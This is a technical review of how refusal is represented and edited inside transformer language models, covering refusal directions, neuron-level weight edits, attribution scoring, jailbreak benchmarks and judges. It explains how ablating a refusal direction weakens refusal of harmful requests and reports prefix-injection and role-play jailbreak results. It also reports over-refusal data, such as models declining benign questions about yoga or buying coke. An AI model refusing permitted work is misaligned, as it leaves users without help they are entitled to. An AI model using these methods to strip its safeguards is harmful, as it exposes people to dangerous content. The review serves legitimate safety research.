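# Locating and editing refusal behaviour inside transformer language models

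## Refusal and the parts of a transformer that can be edited

A chat model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. After pretraining, developers train language models to refuse requests for help with fraud, harassment, weapons and the like. Asked for a racist tweet, most chat models reply with some version of "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this". *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as fulfilling an unsafe request if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. It counts every other reply as a refusal, whatever the wording.

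The same training can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a request that "sounds harmful but is actually benign", in the words of a judge prompt from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026). In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it refused as if they had asked for illegal drugs. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their 250 safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. They suspect lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a word such as "kill" and misses that the sentence is about killing a Python process. Removing the system prompt reduced full refusals to 14%.

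Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful prompts tends to make it refuse harmless ones too. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on examples of refusal with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices throughout the network. The model gave harmful answers to 17.0% of harmful prompts, down from 50.3%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 18.8%, and its accuracy on school maths problems dropped by about four and a half points. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a similar method and got a much worse result. Across six models and five categories of harm, the fine-tuned models refused 93–100% of harmful prompts and 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. The training data contained only refusals, with no harmless requests answered normally, so some of this over-refusal probably comes from the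 data and not from the number of weights changed.

Researchers who want to change refusal while leaving most of the model alone can add a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, but every request then needs this extra step. Editing the weights adds no work at run time, but researchers disagree about what to target. The candidates include a single direction in the model's shared internal state, columns of one feed-forward matrix, attention heads, and weights that a learning algorithm selects from many matrices at once.

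### One layer in equations

A transformer splits text into tokens and carries a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*,

$$x^{\text{attn}}_\ell = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x^{\text{attn}}_\ell + m_\ell,$$

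where $x_\ell$ is the residual vector entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $m_\ell$ is the feed-forward update. No block overwrites the stream. A block can cancel earlier content only by adding its negative. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of parallel heads, each with query, key, value and output weights. Let $h_t$ be the residual vector at position $t$ after a rescaling step called normalisation. A head computes

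$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \quad k_s = W_K h_s, \quad v_s = W_V h_s, \quad \alpha_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_{s \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

and adds $W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts} v_s$ to the stream at position $t$. Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query vector, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The queries and keys settle which earlier tokens the head draws on. The values and the output matrix settle what it copies from them. The full update $a_\ell$ is the sum over heads.

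The feed-forward block, or MLP, treats each position separately. In most current open models it has a gated form:

$$m = W_{\text{down}}\left[\phi(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot (W_{\text{up}} h)\right].$$

The two input projections $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ turn $h$ into two longer vectors (14,336 entries in Llama-3.1-8B). The function $\phi$ squashes negative numbers towards zero, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and the output projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the product back to the width of the residual stream. The structure is easier to see as a sum over hidden units:

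$$z_i = \phi(g_i^\top h)\,(u_i^\top h), \qquad m = \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

with $g_i$ and $u_i$ the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $d_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. So each neuron has one row in each input projection, which together fix how strongly it fires, and one column in the output projection, which fixes what it adds to the stream when it does.

### A block with four neurons

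Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and a block has four neurons. Let $h = (1, 2, -1)$, and let $\phi$ replace negative numbers with zero (real models use a smoother function).

| Neuron | Row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ | Row of $W_{\text{up}}$ | Activation $z_i$ | Column of $W_{\text{down}}$ | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 × 1 = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
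| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2 × 1 = 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 × 3 = 0 | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | 3 × 1 = 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | (−3, 0, 3) |

The block's output is the sum of the last column, $(-2, 2, 5)$. If we change neuron 2's output column from $(0, 1, 1)$ to $(1, 1, 0)$, all four activations stay the same, and neurons 1, 3 and 4 add what they did before. Neuron 2 now adds $(2, 2, 0)$, so the output becomes $(0, 2, 3)$. In general, changing column $i$ by $\Delta d_i$ changes the output by $z_i \Delta d_i$.

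That formula is most of the appeal of columns as a unit. An edit to column 3 would do nothing at all on this input, because neuron 3 is silent. If some neuron fires on harmful prompts and stays near zero on harmless ones, an edit to its column alters the first group and spares the second. (Later layers do read the altered stream, so the change spreads from there.)

In the same block, doubling neuron 2's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ doubles its activation, so the neuron adds $(0, 4, 4)$, in the same direction as before. Zeroing the third *row* of $W_{\text{down}}$, which holds one weight for every neuron, sets the third coordinate of the output to zero, removing 2 from neuron 2's contribution and 3 from neuron 4's.

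### What papers call a neuron

Papers on refusal use these words inconsistently, which matters when comparing their results. Yu and colleagues count every row of all three feed-forward matrices as a neuron. A row of the gate or up projection corresponds to a hidden unit, but one of their "down neurons" is a single coordinate of the residual stream, like the third row in the toy block. In an appendix, they reimplement a competing method, SN-Tune, which treats a row of the up projection and the matching *column* of the down projection as one unit.

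Kasliwal and colleagues select "channels" and map each one to a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, their name for the down projection. This contradicts their appendix, which counts 4,096 channels per block in Llama-3.1-8B. That is the width of the residual stream, whereas the down projection has 14,336 columns. If the count is right, their mask selects residual coordinates, which would naturally correspond to rows of $W_{\text{out}}$. Some libraries add to the confusion by storing the transposed matrix, so a "row" in the code is a column in the equation.

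From here on, matrices multiply column vectors from the left, as in the equations above. A *neuron* or *channel* is one hidden unit, together with its row in each input projection and its column in the output projection. The term *output projection* covers $W_{\text{down}}$, $W_{\text{out}}$ and MLP2. A row of the output projection is called a *residual coordinate*, even where the original paper uses another term.

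### Three ways to score a unit

Researchers decide which units matter for refusal by giving each an attribution score. The method that needs the least compute is to run the model on harmful and harmless prompts and compare each unit's activations. The refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, extends this comparison to a whole vector. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations, is a more flexible version. All of these methods detect only correlation. A unit's activation may differ between the two sets of prompts because it tracks a topic such as violence, even if the unit plays no part in refusal.

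Intervening gives stronger evidence. In ablation, researchers switch a unit off or replace its output with an uninformative value, then check whether the behaviour changes. In patching, they replace the unit's value with the one it took on another prompt or in another run. Weng and colleagues combine the two methods. They disturb attention updates early in the network, restore later feed-forward updates to their undisturbed values, and measure how much of the effect on refusal disappears.

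Ablation needs a control, because general damage to a model can also stop it refusing. For comparison, Yu and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen units. This cut the refusal rate from 61.0% to 22.6% in Qwen-2.5-7B but raised it slightly in Mistral-7B. A drop in refusals after a targeted ablation therefore means little without knowing the effect of a random ablation of the same size. Ablation can also miss units that contribute to refusal, because if two units can each do the job, removing only one of them has no visible effect.

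Testing units one at a time is also slow, because each of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would need its own runs. Using gradients is faster, since a single backward pass gives the slope of some measure $M$ of the behaviour with respect to every unit at once. Multiplying a unit's slope by the size of a proposed change to that unit gives an estimate of how much $M$ would change.

The estimate fails where the slope at the starting point is unrepresentative. Suppose $M = \min(u, 1)$, the unit has value $u = 2$ in the original run, and patching would set it to 0. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero, though the patch really lowers $M$ from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope along a path from the original value $u$ to the replacement $u'$:

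$$\text{score}(u) = (u' - u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial u}\bigl(u + s(u' - u)\bigr)\,ds.$$

In the example, the slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by (0 − 2) gives −1, which is the true change.

This repair is often necessary for refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues compare a run in which the reply opens with a refusal against one in which it opens with compliance. Their $M$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the refusing run. When nothing has moved, the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its slope is zero for every unit, so a plain gradient taken at that point would score the whole network as irrelevant. They average the gradient over three steps of the path, which avoids this problem but only coarsely approximates an integral.

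### Reading, producing and editing

A high score may mark a place where a researcher can read information, a place where the model produces the behaviour, or a place where an edit works well. There is a good deal of evidence that these need not be the same place.

The oldest finding is that how accurately a probe can read information from a model is a poor guide to how much that information affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this to 2021 work on "amnesic probing", in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and then observed the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models. Probes could read the number of objects from certain final-layer tokens that no longer affected the answer, and swapping middle-layer tokens changed the answer even though probes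 recovered little from them. For refusal, this means that a part of the model where harmfulness is easy to read may have little to do with whether the model refuses.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering (adding a vector to the running state) works best at an earlier layer than the one where probes do best. The proposed reason is that once information is fully legible, the model has little room left to act on it differently. This explanation fitted two model families closely but failed on a third, MiniCPM, where steering worked best in late layers. In a study of medical errors, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). The same paper cites a 2023 result that knowing where a fact is stored did not predict which edits would succeed.

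None of this transfers automatically to weight edits. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) distinguishes steering, which tests whether one can control a frozen model as it runs, from editing or training weights, which tests whether one can change the model. A failure to steer a model is not evidence that changing its weights would fail. Much of the disagreement about where refusal "is" comes from comparing reading results with editing results as though they measured the same thing.

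### Benchmarks and judges

Most studies of refusal editing draw on the same few tests.

| Test | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful behaviours sorted by type and topic | Attack success rate |
| AdvBench | 520 harmful instructions, phrased as commands | Attack success rate |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories | Share of requests fulfilled |
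| XSTest | 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe near-copies | Over-refusal, checked against proper refusal |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | General knowledge |
| GSM8K | School-level maths word problems | Step-by-step reasoning |

Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer from the model, as scored by a judge. Many studies measure it without any special attack, by giving the model the prompts directly. *HarmBench* (2024), however, began as a test of attacks, with 18 automated methods and 33 models. Some of its prompts also supply context, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that harmful requests succeed considerably more often when they are set in a realistic context.

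XSTest needs unsafe prompts as well as safe ones because a model that agrees to everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. It is now old, and the classic over-refusal suites are close to saturated for the six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). XSTest still separates good edits from bad ones on the small open models that researchers edit. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages XSTest scores with scores from OR-Bench, a newer over-refusal suite, and uses a judge that also counts indirect refusals.

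MMLU and GSM8K are included because a broken model can look safe. When Xie and colleagues put their unsafe requests into a simple cipher, Mistral-7B's fulfilment rate fell from 67% to zero, mostly because the model could not understand the text. Their definition counts nonsensical replies as refusals. The two tests are only a coarse check, though. One of Kasliwal and colleagues' edits to Llama-3.1-8B lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than a point each but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 8.5 points.

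All the refusal numbers depend on who or what decides that a reply is a refusal. The simplest method is a keyword judge, which looks for stock phrases. Röttger and colleagues give the standard example of its failure. GPT-4, asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the keyword judge recorded a refusal. The errors run in both directions. On safe prompts, the keyword judge put GPT-4's refusal rate at 13.2%, while human readers found 8.4%, including partial refusals. On unsafe prompts, it put the rate for a version of Mistral-7B at 67%, while humans found 96.5%. This is a particular problem for editing studies, because an edit that only changes how a model phrases its refusals will register as a change in how often it refuses.

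Xie and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 37.3, and a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task scored 81.0. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also found that keyword matching agreed poorly with human judgement. Keyword matching is likely to become less reliable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's bare refusals were word-for-word identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

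Model-based judges are better but still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on the same human-labelled replies. HarmBench's classifier, which checks a reply against a description of the harmful behaviour, agreed with humans 88.3% of the time on one dataset. StrongREJECT, which scores refusals as zero and other replies by how specific and convincing they are, reached 89.5%. On a harder set without plain refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time overall, but more than a third of the replies it called successful attacks had been labelled failures by humans.

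Two studies can both report HarmBench results but measure different things. Yu and colleagues use 159 of its prompts and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and they count refusals separately, using the first 150 characters of each reply. For the unmodified Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to 103.8%, so some replies must count as both refusals and successful attacks. Kasliwal and colleagues use 200 prompts and a Mistral-7B judge. For their main refusal rates, they stop each reply at 50 tokens and record a refusal if either of two classifiers flags one. Compared with using one classifier, this rule can only raise the count, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

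## Refusal as a direction in the shared residual stream

Later blocks read only the sum of what earlier blocks have added to the residual stream. If a model refuses when that sum points in a certain direction, dozens of components may each add a little in that direction, and removing one would leave the others in place. In that case, researchers should measure and adjust the direction itself rather than search for a single component responsible for refusal.

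*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) is the standard statement of this position, and most later work either builds on its method or challenges it.

### Difference in means

They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few template tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. For layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the refusal direction is

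$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t),$$

where $x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$ is the residual vector for prompt $t$.

Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions. Two harmful prompts give $(4, 5)$ and $(6, 3)$, with mean $(5, 4)$. Two harmless prompts give $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with mean $(2, 0)$. The difference between the means is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A prompt's dot product with $\hat r$ measures how far it lies along this direction. The harmful prompts score 6.4 and 6.0, and the harmless ones 1.4 and 1.0. Adding $r$ to the first harmless prompt moves it from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$, the same point as the first harmful prompt.

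A real model yields one such vector for each layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on another 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that had the strongest effect on refusal while changing little else. They would not have chosen a vector that separated the two sets of prompts without affecting the model's replies.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* identifies a refusal direction $r$ in each of 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Adding $r$ to the residual stream at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing $r$ weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests.

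Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that their way of extracting the vector is probably not the best one. They also leave open what the vector represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding it, but it may represent something more like "harm" or "danger".

### Giving components credit

Arditi and colleagues also use the direction to score each attention head and feed-forward block, by projecting the component's output onto $\hat r$. Because the stream is a sum that includes these outputs, each projection is that component's contribution to the stream's dot product with $\hat r$.

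The same arithmetic works for the direction itself. A difference between means of sums is a sum of differences between means, so

$$r^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k<\ell}\left(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\right),$$

where $\Delta a_k$ is the mean attention update at layer $k$ on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones, and $\Delta m_k$ is the same for the feed-forward update. (The starting vector drops out because a template token is the same token in every prompt.) In the example, suppose three blocks contribute differences of $(1, 3)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, which sum to $(3, 4)$. Their projections on $\hat r$ are 3, 1 and 1. The block with $(3, -1)$ reacts about as strongly to harmful prompts as the block with $(1, 3)$, but most of its reaction points elsewhere, so it earns a third of the credit. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) splits the direction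 in this way and finds that feed-forward shares are smaller than attention shares and more spread out across layers.

The decomposition also extends to individual neurons. A neuron with activation $z_i$ and output column $d_i$ adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, so its contribution along the refusal direction $\hat r$ is $z_i(\hat r^\top d_i)$. Computing this score requires no gradients or interventions.

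Projecting a component's output onto $\hat r$ measures only what that component writes directly. An early head that detects a dangerous request and triggers a later block scores zero if its own output is perpendicular to $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues also applied their version of this measurement to only one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The eight heads with the largest projections there normally attended to the user's instruction. When a string designed to defeat refusal followed the instruction, their attention moved to that string and their projections dropped. This is consistent with these heads carrying information about the request into the refusal direction, but the test used only one such string.

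### One direction or several

Subtracting one mean from another always gives a single vector, so this method cannot show that the model uses only one direction for refusal. Several groups have since looked for more.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. These included safety refusals, such as those for hate speech and help with crime, and refusals unrelated to harm, such as those for questions too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions clustered together, away from those for missing information or missing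 abilities.

The differences mattered much less once the vectors were added to the residual stream. The test set had 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified model was right exactly half the time on each kind. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 88% of the harmful prompts and at least 85% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% throughout, close to the 50% that a model refusing everything would score. The manner of refusing did change with the direction. The direction from requests that humanise the model produced remarks about not being human, and the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

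Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all control the same refusal behaviour. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the measurements come from steering strengths at which the models refuse nearly everything, where any two directions will look alike. The non-safety directions did approach near-total refusal more gradually as the strength increased. Suppressing directions also separated the kinds of refusal better than adding them did. Weakening the safety direction mostly affected safety refusals and left many of the others in place.

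Sparse autoencoders were used to explain how distinct vectors can have such similar effects. These auxiliary networks rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The 11 directions shared a small core of features, while many other features appeared in only one or two kinds of refusal.

Part of the distance between those directions may reflect topic, since prompts about hate speech and prompts about missing information differ in many ways besides the reason for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or nonexistent. Another has nearly the same wording but is a request for something real and sensitive. The other two are minimal edits of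 these that a model should answer. A typical template is a question about how to find the phone number of some person or thing.

They tested three chat models and three versions that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds. The knowledge direction and the safety direction were well aligned, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common axis, which sounds like stronger evidence. It follows from the cosine, however. They define the common axis as the bisector of the two unit vectors, and two unit vectors with cosine $c$ each project on their bisector by

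$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Putting in 0.70 gives 0.92, and 0.79 gives 0.95. Even two perpendicular vectors would score 0.71.

A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The parts specific to each type became distinct mainly in the last layers. There, the common part favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the type-specific parts separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues describe a process in which refusal is determined first and the reason for it second. Adding either direction generally increased refusals on the answerable prompts, strongly in the retrained Llama model and only slightly in the retrained Gemma.

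Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dropped the averaging and searched for directions by gradient descent. Their training objective rewards a vector if adding it makes the model refuse, and penalises side effects on harmless prompts. They then looked for whole regions in which every vector works. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they define a refusal cone as

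$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In two dimensions with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The coefficients must be non-negative because a negative one would push against refusal. "The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports such cones with up to five dimensions.

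They also point out that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because the downstream layers are nonlinear and a push along one direction can change how strongly the model later expresses another. They still found more than one refusal direction using a stricter test that accounts for this.

Given this, it seems hard to argue that only one direction in the residual stream controls refusal. But gradient descent finds vectors that change refusal when added to the stream, and the model may never produce some of them on its own. So the cones are better evidence of how one can steer a model than of how it normally refuses.

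The choice of vector does seem to matter for improving a model. Wollschläger and colleagues compared their trained directions with difference-in-means directions on XSTest. At a given rate of over-refusal, the trained directions made the model refuse more of the harmful prompts. This is in some tension with the single knob that Joad and colleagues describe, although their finding concerns directions computed from averages or averaged features, which were not trained for selectivity.

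### Estimating the direction before the sum

All of these studies estimate or apply their directions in the accumulated stream. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, argue that this is the wrong place to estimate a direction. They compute the same difference in means on a block's output before the model adds it to the stream. In a transformer, that output can come from attention. They also study Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention and carries information along the text in a recurrent state.

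Each test of a direction uses a gate. A linear probe scores the prompt once, and if the score indicates harm, the gate adds the direction at several layers throughout the reply. The tests use prefix injection, a common jailbreak template that gets harmful answers from both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral-7B 98% of the time. The central experiment keeps the size of the addition fixed and varies the other two choices, with 100 prompts per condition.

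| Where they estimated the direction | Where they added it | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Accumulated stream | 6% | 23% |
| Accumulated stream | Accumulated stream | 100% | 48% |

Where the vector was added made no measurable difference. For Mistral, the 95% intervals of 9–23% and 16–32% overlap, though a sample of this size could easily miss a real gap of several points. At other strengths the two Mistral results sometimes differed, with neither location consistently higher. The exact tie for Falcon-Mamba is expected, because each of its blocks adds only this one output to the stream, so adding a vector to the output is the same operation as adding it to the sum. In a transformer the two are nearly the same, except that only a vector added to the attention output reaches that layer's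 feed-forward block.

Where the direction was estimated made a large difference, but the 100% figure overstates how many harmful requests Falcon-Mamba answered. In the baseline that uses the accumulated-stream direction, only about a tenth of the replies to these prompts were coherent. The rest were repetitive text, and the judge counted them as compliance because they were not refusals.

The accumulated-stream direction does work, but only within a narrow range of strengths. In a separate sweep on Llama-3.1-8B, which measured each push relative to the length of the vector it changed, a 5% push cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left every reply coherent. At 10% the text had begun to break down, and at 15% nothing coherent remained. On Falcon-Mamba, the best setting that Bosco and Srinivasan found for the baseline cut attack success to 41%, still far above 6%. The narrow range helps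 reconcile their result with that of Arditi and colleagues, who induced refusal with a vector taken from the accumulated stream. They added it at one layer, whereas the gate adds its vector at eight in both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral, at a strength that suits the fresh-output direction.

The sum for $r^{(\ell)}$ given earlier suggests why the two estimates differ. A direction from the accumulated stream combines the differences from all earlier blocks, some of which presumably react to topic or tone, while a direction from one fresh output contains only that block's difference. Bosco and Srinivasan offer a similar explanation, but they present their rule as a regularity they observed in every architecture they tried, not as a derived result.

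The feed-forward output worked about as well as the attention output. In Mistral, adding a direction estimated at the feed-forward output cut attack success from 100% to 0%, and the text stayed coherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 27.5% to 2.5%, close to the 0% reached at the attention output, although the range of safe strengths was narrower. Feed-forward blocks do not move information between positions, so a usable direction does not depend on the mixing that attention does. The result also gives no reason to locate refusal in one type of block rather than the other.

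As a defence, the gate adds very little. Bosco and Srinivasan compared it with a rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires. Both reduced attack success to zero on a keyword measure. On a hard set of harmless prompts, the gated model refused 46.3% and the fixed rule 47.5%, against 32.5% for the unmodified model. The gate also fails on longer replies. The main results use 64-token replies. When they let Falcon-Mamba generate 256 tokens, no strength of push both stopped the attack and kept the text coherent. On Mistral, the push raised attack success from 63.5% to 78% for prompts that ask the model to play a character.

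Nearly all of the selectivity comes from the probe. Without it, applying the same push to every prompt raised the refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding requests from 12% to 86% in Falcon-Mamba, from 10% to 87% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 11% to 69% in Mistral.

### From a direction to a change in the weights

Treating refusal as a direction has several advantages. Estimating the direction takes a few hundred prompts and no training, and using it means adding a single vector. The approach has worked on models of very different sizes, and Bosco and Srinivasan extended it beyond transformers. They found that a harm probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B also worked on Falcon-Mamba after a rotation aligned the two models' internal states. With only 64 labelled Falcon-Mamba prompts, a direction transferred from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unfamiliar category at a 5% false-alarm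 rate, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from those 64 prompts alone.

Steering along a direction can only amplify refusal that the model has already learned in training. For example, a probe on the internal states of Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training, separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but steering did not make the model refuse at any strength. Its output stayed the same at lower strengths and became incoherent at higher ones.

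More importantly, a direction does not determine which weights to change. In the two-dimensional example, a developer might want a feed-forward block to add an extra $r = (3, 4)$ on harmful prompts. If a neuron fires at 2 on those prompts, adding $(1.5, 2)$ to its output column achieves this. The same edit to any other neuron that fires at 2 would also work, as would smaller edits to several columns or a change to an attention output matrix. These edits would be indistinguishable on the harmful prompts.

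On harmless prompts they can differ completely, since the strength of a column edit depends on how strongly its neuron fires. If the chosen neuron has an activation of 2 on every prompt, the edit pushes every prompt towards refusal, much as the gate would without its probe. The vector $r$ specifies what the block should write, but not when. The input weights of a well-chosen neuron can supply that condition.

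## Columns of the feed-forward output projection as the unit

If some neurons in a model already fire on harmful requests, a developer can change what those neurons add to the layer's output by editing their output columns and leaving their input weights alone.

Kasliwal and colleagues use columns of the feed-forward output projection as the unit in their method, C-Δθ. They chose this projection because it writes directly to the residual stream and because their attribution scores were highest there in every model and category of harm they analysed.

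### The case for columns

Each neuron corresponds to exactly one column, so a list of neurons is also a list of weights to edit. The mask is easy to store and check because it consists of whole columns, and it is fairly small. The output projections of Llama-3.1-8B hold about 1.9 billion of the model's 8 billion weights, so a fifth of their columns is less than 5% of the model. Edits to different columns of one matrix don't interfere with each other, because changing a column doesn't affect the activations in its own layer.

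There is also a mathematical reason to prefer neurons to coordinates of the residual stream. If someone rotated the axes of the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would compute the same thing, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself. The function $\phi$, however, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activations would change what the model computes. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis.

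Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how much the choice of unit matters in Llama-3.1-8B. They used prompts such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They kept the units with the highest attribution scores, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward block's output. With a better scoring method than integrated gradients, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the preference.

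Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups without choosing a task first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and searched for neurons that repeatedly had high attribution scores together. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing these six greatly changed the next-token probabilities (a median KL divergence of 4.99), while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When they kept only the six, plus four neurons that matter on a wide range of text, and switched off the other 86,006 in those layers, the prediction barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.053).

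This is good evidence that a few neurons can perform a specific function, but such groups account for only part of what the model does. A group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Neither study looked at refusal. Shilov and colleagues also left out the last two layers, where the scores spread over more neurons, but the methods described below find many of their refusal units in the last few layers.

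### How C-Δθ scores its units

Kasliwal and colleagues choose which columns to edit by contrasting refusal with compliance. They use pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that match in topic and style. They add the opening of a refusal to the harmful prompt and the opening of a compliant answer to the harmless one, drawing each from its own pool of more than 100. Because the prompts in a pair share a topic, the activity of a unit that reacts only to the topic should differ little between them.

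For each kind of run, they average the model's next-token probabilities over all the pairs. This gives two reference distributions, $p_{\text{refuse}}$ and $p_{\text{comply}}$. They then use the KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities $p$ on a given input with both:

$$J = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{refuse}}\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{comply}}\,\|\,p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

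where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, to which $p_{\text{refuse}}$ gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $p_{\text{comply}}$ gives 0.1 and 0.9. If the model's own probabilities match the refusing ones, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.76, so $J$ is −1.76. If they match the complying ones, $J$ is +1.76. (Kasliwal and colleagues describe a larger $J$ as closer to refusal, which is the wrong way round for this formula, but the sign makes no difference to a ranking by absolute value.)

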